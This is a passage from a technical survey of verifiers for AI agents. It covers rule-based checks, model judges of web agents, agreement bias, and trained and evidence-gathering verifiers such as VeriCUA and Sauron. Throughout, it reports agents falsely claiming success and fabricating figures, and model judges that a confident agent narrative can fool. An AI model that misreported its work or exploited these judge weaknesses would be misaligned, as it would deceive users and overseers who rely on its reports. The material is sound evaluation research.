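Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but by small margins. The table has one run per configuration, and when Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on τ²-bench, its scores differed by 0.083, more than Veritas's lead there. They had also developed Veritas on tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, so the other two benchmarks are the fairer test. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, they report a comparison with OpenAI's own harness, Codex, on three of the four benchmarks, and Codex beat Veritas on all three.

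The evidence for the authoring principles is stronger. Removing them lowered Veritas's kappa on τ²-bench from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that the underlying coding agent achieved without any of the three additions. With the header and library but no principles, the agent wrote more conditions and rejected more correct attempts. Removing only the library lowered kappa to 0.472. Both drops are several times larger than the difference between the repeated runs.

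One airline task shows how the library can help. A silver member books a basic-economy ticket and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. Claude Code on its own looked through past basic-economy reservations, found none with a bag, and concluded that the allowance was zero, so its check rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With Veritas's three additions, Claude Code found a rule giving silver members two free bags in economy, and inferred that basic economy allows one.

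The inference was right, but the rule came from another τ²-bench task. A travel company using this method would need to supply its own policies, and would do better to state the baggage allowance than to let the coding agent infer it.

When a correct answer isn't available, a check can sometimes create a case with a known answer. In one TB-Science task, the agent writes a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment starts with a placeholder function that always returns the centre of the plate. A check written without Veritas's additions used signals from an undamaged plate and required only a valid coordinate, so the placeholder passed. It failed Veritas's check, which simulated damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 cm of the actual damage.

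Most of the attempts in these tests are constructed, which can hide a check's weaknesses. One Terminal-Bench task asks for the positions of certain amino acids in six proteins, and the official test accepts only the exact answer. Veritas's check verified the format and that each position contained a cysteine, the right type of amino acid. It agreed with the official verdict on all seven attempts in the test set, but the six wrong attempts had either no answer file or a damaged one. None listed the wrong cysteines in the right format, which would have passed Veritas's check.

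The comparison also treats the official verdicts as correct, although the gates from the previous section can't catch every fault in an official checker.

### Too strict or too lenient

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated checks are mostly too strict and official ones mostly too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks did not accept 18 of the 33 reference solutions, and at most 7 of those cases can be due to missing verdicts. To test official checkers, the researchers removed one part at a time from the reference solutions in DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete solution received full marks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, one checker for a data-processing task compared five totals and gave full marks even when every transaction belonged to "unknown customer".

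The other audits seem to contradict this. OpenAI and Dong et al. found official checks that were too strict, while Shi et al. found generated checks that were too lenient. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which attempts each group examined. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that a model kept failing, and Dong et al. looked only at rejected attempts, so both were much more likely to find good work that a checker had rejected than bad work that it had accepted.

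Zhang and colleagues mostly tested checkers with damaged versions of correct solutions, which reveals whether the checkers accept bad work. None of the official τ²-bench checkers rejected a correct variant, but those variants differed from the reference solution only by harmless additions.

Veritas's coding agent writes its checks without seeing a reference solution, so the reference can fail them. The generated checkers from Shi and colleagues had all accepted the reference answer, which makes them less likely to be too strict but doesn't show that they can catch an error.

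## Model judges that read the record and how they fail

A rule-based check can test only conditions written in advance. A model judge receives the task and some or all of the record, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Nobody has to write a program for each task, and the judge can accept a solution nobody anticipated, such as a refund split across two charges. But its verdict can depend on how the agent describes its own work, and it sometimes gives credit for things that don't appear in the material it received.

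The best-documented designs judge agents that use websites. Suppose the travel company's agent cancels B-417 by clicking through the booking site. Its record then contains screenshots, a log of clicks and typed text, and the closing message.

### Three designs for web agents

**The WebVoyager benchmark's judge** (2024) is a model that reads the task, the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and returns success or failure. It sees at most the last 30 screenshots by default, and it does not read the log of actions. According to Rosset and colleagues, it agreed with human labels on 85.3% of 300 tasks (a kappa of 0.70), about as often as people agreed with each other.

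**WebJudge** (2025) leaves out the agent's final answer, which may be false, and filters the screenshots, because a long record can overwhelm the model. A model extracts key points from the task, such as "B-417 is cancelled" and "the refund has gone out". It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, discards those below a threshold, and judges the attempt from the key points, the remaining screenshots and the full action log. In one comparison, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Because WebJudge never reads the final answer, it would miss a false claim there, such as the agent telling a customer to expect $150 after refunding $120.

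Microsoft's **Universal Verifier** (April 2026) reads the action log, the screenshots and the final answer, and divides the work among many model calls:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt. Each criterion is worth a number of points. Some criteria are conditional, such as reporting the price of a window seat, which applies only if a direct flight exists.
2. A model scores the rubric from the agent's text and actions, without screenshots.
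3. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion. The verifier keeps the highest-rated few for each criterion and prefers later ones in a tie, because they show the most recent state.
4. A model notes what the selected screenshots show about each criterion. The verifier then drops criteria whose conditions don't hold and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that the screenshots contradict.
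5. A model scores the whole rubric again, now with the visual evidence. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
6. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and deducts points for them.
7. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
8. A final pass classifies each failure and locates the step where it happened.

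The rubric gives the process score, and step 7 gives the outcome verdict. If the payment page is down and the agent reports this clearly, it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome, because the customer has no refund.

The verifier scores the rubric twice to catch fabrications. A model that can see the screenshots may find support in them for a claim the agent had no basis for making. A difference between the two scores marks the claim for closer inspection. In one case, an agent summarising a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement in image captioning, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

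All this takes many more model calls. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, judging a record with 47 screenshots against a rubric of 3 criteria took 65 calls. Many of the calls can run in parallel.

### What the design and the model each contribute

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on the outcome labels of their two test sets:

| Judge | Model | Kappa, internal / external | False acceptance, internal / external | False rejection, internal / external |
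|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

Switching to GPT-5.2 made WebVoyager's judge stricter, as it did WebJudge. On the internal set, the WebVoyager judge's false acceptance rate fell from 0.45 to 0.10, while its false rejection rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Both judges still had much lower kappas than the Universal Verifier running on the same model, and Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design.

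The design matters more for kappa, but the paper's ablation suggests that the low false acceptance rate owes more to the model. WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o accepted 45% of the internal failures and had a kappa of 0.31. Switching to the Universal Verifier's design, still on GPT-4o, lowered false acceptance to 36% and raised kappa to 0.53. Keeping WebVoyager's design and changing only the model lowered false acceptance to 10% and raised kappa to 0.43. A company that ran the Universal Verifier on a cheaper model could therefore lose most of its protection against false acceptances.

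Rosset and colleagues also claim to have reduced false positive rates to "near zero". That fits the internal set but not the external one, where the rate is 8%. The paper doesn't report precision, but we can recover it from F1 and recall. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall,

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

The verifier's F1 of 0.65 and recall of 0.69 give a precision of about 0.61, close to the 62% estimated earlier from the error rates. This means that about four in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. It accepted only about 19 attempts, so the true precision could be from about 0.4 to 0.8. Against the labels that annotators gave before seeing its verdicts, its precision was about 0.73, but its recall was much lower.

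The verifier is still a large improvement over WebVoyager's judge on GPT-4o, which has a precision of 0.22 by the same formula, and WebJudge on o4-mini, which has a precision of 0.29.

### Agreement bias

Someone asks an agent to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature in a category. The agent searches and adds the first result to the cart, without sorting by price or checking out. A model judge marks this as a success. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to approve flawed attempts **agreement bias**. They measured it on about 1,300 attempts from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites where many instructions include images.

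The models accepted between 80% and 96% of the successful attempts, but also between 22% (GPT-5) and 66% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) of the failures. The reference labels came from the benchmarks' official checkers, which can be wrong, though the researchers had first corrected clear faults in the VisualWebArena ones. Detailed instructions helped only a little. On VisualWebArena, a judge caught 53% of failures with criteria written for the benchmark and 47% without them. When the judge could answer only "success" or "failure", with no "partial success" option, it caught only 36%.

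Neither a persuasive closing message nor a judge's preference for its own model can fully explain the bias. The judges did not see the text that the agents wrote, and the bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families.

Sampling a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict barely helps. In the main test, voting raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 48%. A majority vote returns whichever verdict the model gives more often, so it can make a mostly wrong judge more consistently wrong. When the researchers sampled many verdicts on the failed VisualWebArena attempts, only 48% were correct.

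Andrade and colleagues get better results by having the model describe what a good attempt should involve, based on the task and the opening screenshot, before it judges the attempt against that description. GPT-4.1 mini then caught 65% of failures instead of 40%, while its recall fell from 96% to 92%. For GPT-5, the share of failures caught rose from 78% to 87%, and recall fell by one point. The gain was larger than any loss of recall for every model in the comparison, so the method does more than make judges stricter. The Universal Verifier also writes its rubric before looking at the attempt.

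Some of the new rejections are debatable. If an agent buys the first search result and that item happens to be the cheapest, the official checker passes the run. The two-step judge may fail it because the agent never compared prices, even though the user got the right product.

### Reliance on the agent's own text

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer and older models as judges of 1,019 agents' attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktops. Three annotators labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges read what the agent wrote about its reasoning and actions, plus the last five screenshots.

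Wrong acceptances still outnumbered wrong rejections by about three to one overall, and by two to one among the strongest judges. This bias varied a lot between models, with Qwen3-VL-30B accepting 54% of the failures, GPT-4o 31% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12%. A few models made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances, including GPT-5.2, the model behind the Universal Verifier. That verifier's low false acceptance rate may therefore come partly from GPT-5.2 being strict whatever instructions it is given.

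Sun, Cheng and colleagues also removed the agent's reasoning and actions from what the judges could read, which changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Changing the selection of screenshots altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts and left accuracy almost unchanged. The researchers infer that judges rely on the agent's narrative, and that this is why a confident claim of success fools them.

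The experiment supports the first half of that claim better than the second. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. If the reasoning mainly misled the judges, accuracy should have risen. The reasoning appears to help on most attempts and mislead on some. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether judges would accept fewer failures that look like successes if they didn't see the reasoning.

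Those failures make up much of OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 attempts drawn mostly from cases on which the annotators disagreed. About 70% of the attempts are failures, so rejecting all of them would be about as accurate as the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which was right on 69.7%. Opus did, however, recognise about 70% of both the successes and the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 87.7% of the full set but accepted more than half of the failures in the hard subset. A company would see lower error rates on ordinary attempts, because the researchers selected these cases for their difficulty.

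### Invented criteria

A rubric can cause errors by including requirements the user never set. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three added requirements, it scored 5 out of 6, above the passing threshold of 0.8.

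An agent can also lose points several times for one mistake when criteria depend on each other. Another task asks for the members of two boy bands and the net worth of the one with the longest surname. The agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It should lose points for that choice, but not again for the net worth if it then looked up Timberlake's correctly. The Universal Verifier grades each criterion on what the agent could reasonably do with the information it had at that step. This makes the process score fairer, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so the verifier needs a separate outcome verdict.

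When Rosset and colleagues had a single model call both write the rubric and score the attempt, the model wrote criteria that matched what the agent had done. Separating the two steps fixed this, and they estimate that better rubrics account for roughly half of the verifier's gain in kappa.

In another test, a coding agent wrote the verifier's prompts. Starting from blank prompts and a list of design principles, it reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the human expert. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording for individual cases, whereas the expert found general rules, such as separating minor faults from critical ones. The agent did find improvements when it started from the expert's best version. The most effective one showed the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome and required that model to name a specific critical fault before failing an attempt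 that had earned at least 95% of the points.

### Evidence that the judge did not see

An agent looking for the highest-ranked hockey team in the Western Conference opens the Central Division's table but not the Pacific Division's. Every screenshot is consistent with its answer, so a judge can catch the error only if it notices that the Pacific table is missing. The Universal Verifier's instructions treat this omission as a failure, but they allow an agent to conclude that a business has no online booking if none of the business's pages show any.

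A judge can miss decisive evidence even when the record contains it. If the judge reads only the last few screenshots, it can miss a decisive one in the middle, and if it reads them all, it has to find that one among dozens. Rosset and colleagues argue that selecting screenshots for each criterion solves both problems. However, their comparison with the older judges changes the rubric, scoring and screenshot selection together, so we can't tell from it how much the selection contributes.

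In OSReward, showing judges anywhere from 1 to 16 of the last screenshots changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no clear trend. Screenshots may matter more than this suggests, because the judges also had the agent's text, and the last sixteen screenshots from a run of a hundred steps may leave out the important one. In the hard subset, judges had more trouble with failures where the agent misread the screen than with planning failures, which show up in the text. Better-chosen screenshots might help judges catch these misreadings, even if adding more from the end of the run does not.

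Shi and colleagues at Scale AI found a similar gap in a judge of office documents. The reference answer for a financial memo deserved full marks, but the judge gave it 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables and dropped the charts. The judge wrote that it could not verify the chart data, but marked those items correct anyway.

The judge was too strict in giving a perfect memo half the marks, and too lenient in giving credit for charts it had not read. On a memo with bad charts, that credit would have been a false acceptance. When the researchers added a vision model to read the charts, the reference memo's score rose to 0.98. The new judge also detected that a leading model had drawn a loss as a gain, and gave its memo 0.35.

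Andrade and colleagues describe an even clearer case, in which a judge approved an answer that nothing in the agent's record supported. A judge should be able to answer "cannot tell" for an item, and its designers should check what evidence it receives. An easy way to check is to run the judge on an answer known to be perfect, as Scale AI did. A second run with the charts removed would show whether the judge gives credit when evidence is missing.

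### Different scores for the same file

Shi and colleagues also gave their production judge three identical copies of one output. It scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a rule-based check gave all three the same score. These differences matter when developers use the scores to rank attempts or set rewards, since one copy would score higher than another for no reason. They would not matter with a pass mark of 0.8, because every copy would fail.

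Yes-or-no verdicts also vary between runs. In the OSReward tests, rerunning the same judge on the same attempts at a moderate level of randomness changed 6% to 9% of the verdicts. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so a benchmark score can look stable even when individual verdicts change. The Universal Verifier's rubrics vary between runs too. Its kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, so a gain of a few hundredths after a prompt change may be due to chance.

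Designers can average several runs of a judge, and the Universal Verifier can take the median rubric score and a majority vote on the outcome. This reduces random variation but not errors that the judge makes every time. Combining different judges has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same attempts. In the OSReward tests, a vote among the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. On 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

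### Training a verifier on labelled attempts

Good judges are expensive to use in reinforcement learning, which can require millions of verdicts. Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that judging the full OSReward set once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, which is at most 10 cents per attempt. Developers can instead train a smaller model just for judging.

They collect attempts with known outcomes, show the model the task and the record, and train it to predict the label. If $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $s$ is the probability of success that the model gives, a standard training loss is

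$$-\,y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

The loss is small when the model gives successes a high probability and failures a low one. The labels for code can come from running tests, but people may have to label other work, which is slow. The 1,019 labels in OSReward took about 800 hours.

The researchers therefore used other models to label the training data for their own verifier, OS-Shepherd. Several strong judges scored each attempt, and the researchers kept only the roughly 85% of attempts on which the judges largely agreed. The training examples also include a judge's written reasoning, so OS-Shepherd learns to explain its verdict. The larger of its two versions was right on 85.6% of the OSReward attempts, with a false acceptance rate of about 14% and a false rejection rate of 15%. It was about four points less accurate than the best judge, at a small fraction of the cost.

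Keeping only the attempts on which the judges agree removes many bad labels, but not the ones that all the judges get wrong. If the judges all tend to accept incomplete work, some failures will enter the training set as successes. This filter also discards the attempts on which the judges disagree, which are probably the ones a new verifier most needs to learn from.

A verifier trained on correct labels can also learn to rely on the wrong cues. If successful agents usually write calm, tidy notes, the verifier can lower its loss by recognising that style. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that verifiers which assess code without running it can be sensitive to such cues. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found evidence of this when it tested how much the final code change affected the predictions of a verifier for coding agents. The verifier relied heavily on other parts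 of the record, such as the agent's thoughts. In one case, it approved an incorrect fix to a mathematics library while attending most to passages of the agent's thinking. The paper proposes hybrid verifiers, which combine such a model's score with the results of running tests on the code.

### Choosing a threshold

A score has to become a verdict before anyone can act on it. The simplest rule is to accept an attempt if its score is at least some threshold $t$. Suppose a trained verifier scores the travel company's 1,000 cancellations, of which 100 truly succeeded:

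| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 270 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Raising the threshold never increases recall or the false acceptance rate. It usually raises precision, but can lower it if a few failures have the highest scores.

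If the scores are **calibrated**, meaning that 80% of the attempts with a score of 0.8 succeed, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two errors. With $c_A$ and $c_R$ again as the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, accepting an attempt with score $s$ has an expected cost of $(1-s)c_A$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $s\,c_R$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$s > \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_R}$$

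If a false refund message does 30 times as much harm as holding back a true one, the threshold should be 30/31, or about 0.97. If the two errors do equal harm, it should be 0.5.

Many verifiers aren't calibrated, because their designers care mainly about picking the best of several attempts at one task. A verifier could do this well while scoring every attempt at an easy task above 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one below 0.4, as long as it ranked a correct attempt first in each task. A threshold of 0.5 for both tasks would then accept every failure at the easy task and reject every success at the hard one. *SWE-RM* (2025) makes this point about coding verifiers and argues that developers should also measure classification accuracy and calibration. Even a well-calibrated verifier can become miscalibrated when the agent changes, since a score of 0.8 may correspond to a different chance of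 success if the new agent succeeds much more or less often.

A judge that returns only yes or no also has a threshold, but nobody can see or adjust it, and changing the model can move it. That may be part of what happened when the researchers switched the older web judges to GPT-5.2. A numerical score would have let them move the threshold back.

### Scores from the model's probabilities

A designer can get finer scores from a judge without training anything by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose a judge rates two attempts from 1 to 20. It gives the first attempt a 60% probability of 18 and a 40% probability of 14, and the second a 90% probability of 18 and a 10% probability of 14. Both attempts get 18 if the judge outputs the most likely score, but their averages are 16.4 and 17.6, so the second ranks higher.

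*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this average. It scores each attempt several times on separate criteria, such as whether the attempt meets the specification and whether the logs show errors. The final score is the mean across all criteria and repetitions.

On Terminal-Bench, an ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, a single evaluation scored the successful one higher 74.7% of the time, rising to 77.5% with 16 evaluations. The gain levels off because repeated evaluations share the same bias.

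Breaking ties can mean choosing the wrong attempt. In one comparison, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Both attempts made the query faster, but only one had checked its results against the original. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary judge chose the correct attempt 12 times and tied the other 88. The finer scores favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. That is better for a developer who has to pick one attempt than tossing a coin after each tie, which would be right about 56 times. But a company that could send ties to a person might find the ordinary judge's 88 ties more useful than 23 wrong choices.

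### Why scores cluster around one half

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that this method's scores were very close together when they compared it with their own Agent-as-a-Verifier. They used five attempts at each of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, and every task had both successes and failures. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, and none was below 0.346 or above 0.625. In 14 of the tasks, the top two scores differed by less than 0.02, so a small random change could have changed which attempt the method chose.

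One reason may be that the test used GPT-5.6-luna, which does not expose its probabilities. The model had to write its scores as text, so the test left out the averaging that distinguishes LLM-as-a-Verifier. This version ranked a successful attempt first in 24 of the 36 tasks, compared with about 28 for a version that used probabilities from a different model.

The formula for comparing attempts may also produce the clustering. Kwok and colleagues rescale each score $R$ to lie between 0 and 1, then calculate how strongly the verifier prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$:

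$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

The two scores can differ by at most 1, so the preference always falls between about 0.27 and 0.73. The method ranks attempts by their average preference over several comparisons. The two preferences in each comparison add up to 1, so they average 0.5.

Sun, Chen and colleagues do not say whether the 180 scores are these averages. If they are, the clustering is weak evidence of how sure the verifier was. An attempt would need an average lead of about 0.2, or nearly four points on the 20-point scale, to reach 0.55.

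An average preference also can't show on its own whether an attempt succeeded. If all five attempts at a task failed, their preferences would still average 0.5, and one would still rank first. For B-417, the travel company has only one attempt, made on a live system, and needs to know whether the refund went through. It would have to use the underlying score $R$ and set a threshold by testing the verifier on cancellations with known outcomes.

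## Verifiers that gather their own evidence

A judge that only reads the record can't check a claim when the record lacks the evidence. If the travel company's agent never opened the payment ledger, none of its screenshots show a ledger entry, and giving the judge a better model or a longer prompt won't change that. Some newer verifiers can open the ledger themselves.

In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a user asks an agent to stop the notifications on an Ubuntu desktop, and the agent claims to have turned on "Do Not Disturb". The verifier finds nothing decisive in the agent's screenshots, so it takes a new screenshot of the desktop and sees a notification still showing. It then runs several shell commands to make sure and concludes that the task failed.

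This kind of verifier chooses each inspection based on what it has already found, and it ties each finding to a source. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), a finding consists of the attempt, the statement being tested, the observations with their sources, and an assessment that includes the remaining uncertainty. For B-417, a finding might link the statement "a $120 refund went to the customer's card" to one row of the ledger, so that anyone who doubts the verdict can check that row.

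Access to the environment seems to help. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could use tools and inspect the environment had an F1 that was 0.13 higher on average than judges that could only read. But a verifier with access also has to decide what to check and when to stop. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a task that requires notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes is enough to establish failure, but GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and kept scrolling without reaching a verdict.

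A larger model did not fix this. When Wang, Lu and colleagues let off-the-shelf models choose the checks, GPT-5.4 and a small 4-billion-parameter model both agreed with the official checkers on 68% to 70% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. Training the small model on the outcomes of its own verification attempts raised its agreement to 74%. Most of that gain came on desktop tasks, the only kind it trained on, and agreement on web tasks rose by little more than a percentage point. Their system, VeriCUA, has the same name as a different verifier from Google and the University of Hong Kong.

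### VeriCUA's checks and rules

The Google and Hong Kong version of VeriCUA starts work once the agent has stopped. With access to the live booking system, it would check B-417 like this:

1. It inspects the context, listing the applications, folders and database tables within reach. Here it would find the bookings table and the payment ledger.
2. It writes a rubric from the customer's request and from what it found, marking each requirement as mandatory or optional. The context can show where to look for a refund, but it can't add a mandatory requirement that the request doesn't support.
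3. It writes checks, if possible two for each mandatory requirement, using different sources. Each check combines some read-only operations with a test of what they return. The test can be a line of code or a question for a model.
4. The software around the model runs the reads and attaches the source to each finding. It rejects any finding that cites a read that never took place.
5. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. One confirmation from stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it as unmet takes two separate refutations. The attempt succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. In all other cases the verifier abstains.

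Requiring a second refutation protects the agent when a check looks in the wrong folder and finds nothing. But one confirmation is enough, so a single badly written check that matches the wrong ledger row could mark the refund as met.

Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on three benchmarks against a judge that saw only the final screenshot and against scripts that a model wrote for each task. Everything ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the official checkers supplied the reference labels. Abstentions count as rejections:

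| Benchmark | Verifier | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phones) | Screenshot judge | 79.3% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 100% |
| | Generated scripts | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktops) | Screenshot judge | 68.2% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 100% |
| | Generated scripts | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% | 100% |
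| | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | Screenshot judge | 42.9% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| | Generated scripts | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% | 70% |

The AndroidWorld false acceptance rates are slightly unreliable. VeriCUA falsely accepted 3 of 41 failures (7.3%) according to another table in the paper, and the other percentages fit a set of only 74 attempts.

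The trade-off is clearest on OSWorld, where the agent succeeded in about 160 of 361 attempts. The scripts accepted 125 of those successes and 52 failures, while VeriCUA accepted 114 successes and 28 failures. VeriCUA made 24 fewer false acceptances than the scripts, but also 11 fewer correct ones. The published rates imply that it marked only about 4 of the 46 successes it missed as failures and abstained on the rest.

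VeriCUA's precision on OSWorld may be higher than reported. According to Sun and colleagues, the official checker was wrong about roughly 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances, and correcting those labels would raise precision to about 93%. However, they don't report a similar review of the scripts' 52 false acceptances, so it's unclear how correcting the labels for both would change the gap between VeriCUA and the scripts.

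The scripts had unrestricted access to the device, but they also had disadvantages. The model that wrote them did not see the agent's record, the results of the context inspection or the state before the agent started, and each script ran only once. On ScienceBoard, some scripts queried the wrong locations, so VeriCUA's lead there may come as much from inspecting the context first as from its choice of checks or its rules of evidence.

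Sun and colleagues also looked at failures where the agent had reported success. VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports across the three benchmarks, more than either alternative. It wrongly accepted them more often than failures in general, which include attempts where the agent gave up or ran out of steps. On ScienceBoard, the scripts rarely rejected a false report, but they accepted only 28 failures of any kind, so the benchmark can't have contained many more than 28 false reports.

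### When there is only a recording to explore

VeriCUA can also work from a recording. It makes up to three passes, searching forward for support and backward for refutation, and counts a requirement as met only if it finds support in every completed pass. If the recording is not enough to decide whether the task was completed, VeriCUA falls back on a judgment made before the search. It did this for 23% of attempts on WebArena.

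In this setting the extra effort helped much less. On the full set of human-labelled OSReward attempts, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, slightly more than the 87.0% for OSReward's own simple judge, which makes one call to the same Gemini model. The simple judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 88.2% against 86.3%. The best of the three judges that Sun and colleagues chose for their main comparison was right 83.7% of the time.

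On OSReward's hard subset, VeriCUA's accuracy was 13 points higher than the simple judge's (70.4% against 57.0%), but its balanced accuracy was only 3 points higher. About 70% of the attempts in this subset are failures, so most of the 13 points could come from rejecting more attempts. The case for active verification therefore depends on access to the live state, since rereading a fixed recording more carefully seems to add little on ordinary attempts.

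### Sauron's claim-by-claim checking

Sauron, from Scale AI and the University of Arizona, checks an attempt against each criterion in a rubric it is given. A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the task to guide the search. A separate investigator then handles each group.

The investigator reads the record and the state through bounded queries and never loads either in full. For example, it can run a search that returns at most 20 matches, then request one event or one stored value. No reply can exceed 24,000 characters. For B-417, it might search the record for refund calls, open the one it needs, and read the matching ledger entry.

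The investigator's conclusions from these reads are only proposals until they are checked. Suppose it proposes that "the ledger shows a refund of $120" and cites the entry. A second component retrieves that entry and compares the amounts. If the entry contains $12, the claim goes back to the investigator with the reason for its rejection. Exact values need only a mechanical comparison, but a claim that requires interpretation, such as "the customer agreed to the cancellation", goes to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage.

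The investigator can then propose a verdict on the criterion, and a final check accepts the verdict only if verified claims support it. When an investigator handles a large group of criteria and one of them applies to "all" or "every" item, another model call checks whether the evidence covers the whole set. Each verdict comes with a receipt listing the claims it is based on.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model in every verifier, the results were as follows. The positive class for F1 is an unmet criterion:

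| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the final message | F1, all criteria | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and record | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | State before and after | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $20.58 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and record | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $2.35 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $0.76 |

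Sauron was wrong on 65 criteria and Gandalf on 121. Their F1 scores would be about 0.98 and 0.97, with met criteria as the positive class.

Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as Sauron but came last overall, because it marked 1,093 satisfied criteria as unmet. It was designed for code-generation tasks and follows a fixed sequence of steps, so it may be unsuited to judging a personal assistant. Gandalf differs from Sauron in what it can read, and also in how it groups criteria and explores files.

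Tests with parts of Sauron switched off are more informative. When it had no access to the record, its F1 on a smaller test set fell by 0.15. When it did not check claims against their sources, F1 fell by only 0.03, and the cost dropped by 40%. So most of Sauron's accuracy in this test came from access to both sources, and the claim checking that gives the design its name added a little. The 0.15 drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because 354 of the 860 decisions in the smaller set came from planted faults, many visible only in the record.

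All 100 runs come from Scale AI's internal collection and were produced by the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8. Sanayei and colleagues used 50 other runs from that collection to choose Sauron's evidence types and search budgets, then fixed the design before the test. The competing verifiers mostly ran with their released settings. This is a normal way to compare systems, but it gives Sauron an advantage.

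TRAIL, the set of records with errors by other agents, is a useful outside test. On its larger part, Sauron found 73% of the places where annotators had marked an error, compared with 55% for the better of two alternatives. It identified both the place and the type of error in 44% of cases, compared with 25%. On the smaller part, which covers software repair, it identified both in only 10%, though the alternatives did worse. These percentages measure how many of the marked errors a verifier found, so false alarms don't lower them.

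### Agent-as-a-Verifier's certificates

Agent-as-a-Verifier, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, goes furthest in separating the tasks within a verifier. Six model roles propose, run and review the checks, but ordinary code computes the verdict.

One role turns the agent's work into a graph of claims. For B-417, "the customer has her money back" might depend on "the refund call succeeded", which depends on one recorded reply from the payment system. If a supporting claim fails, the intermediate claims that rely on it can't rank higher than it does.

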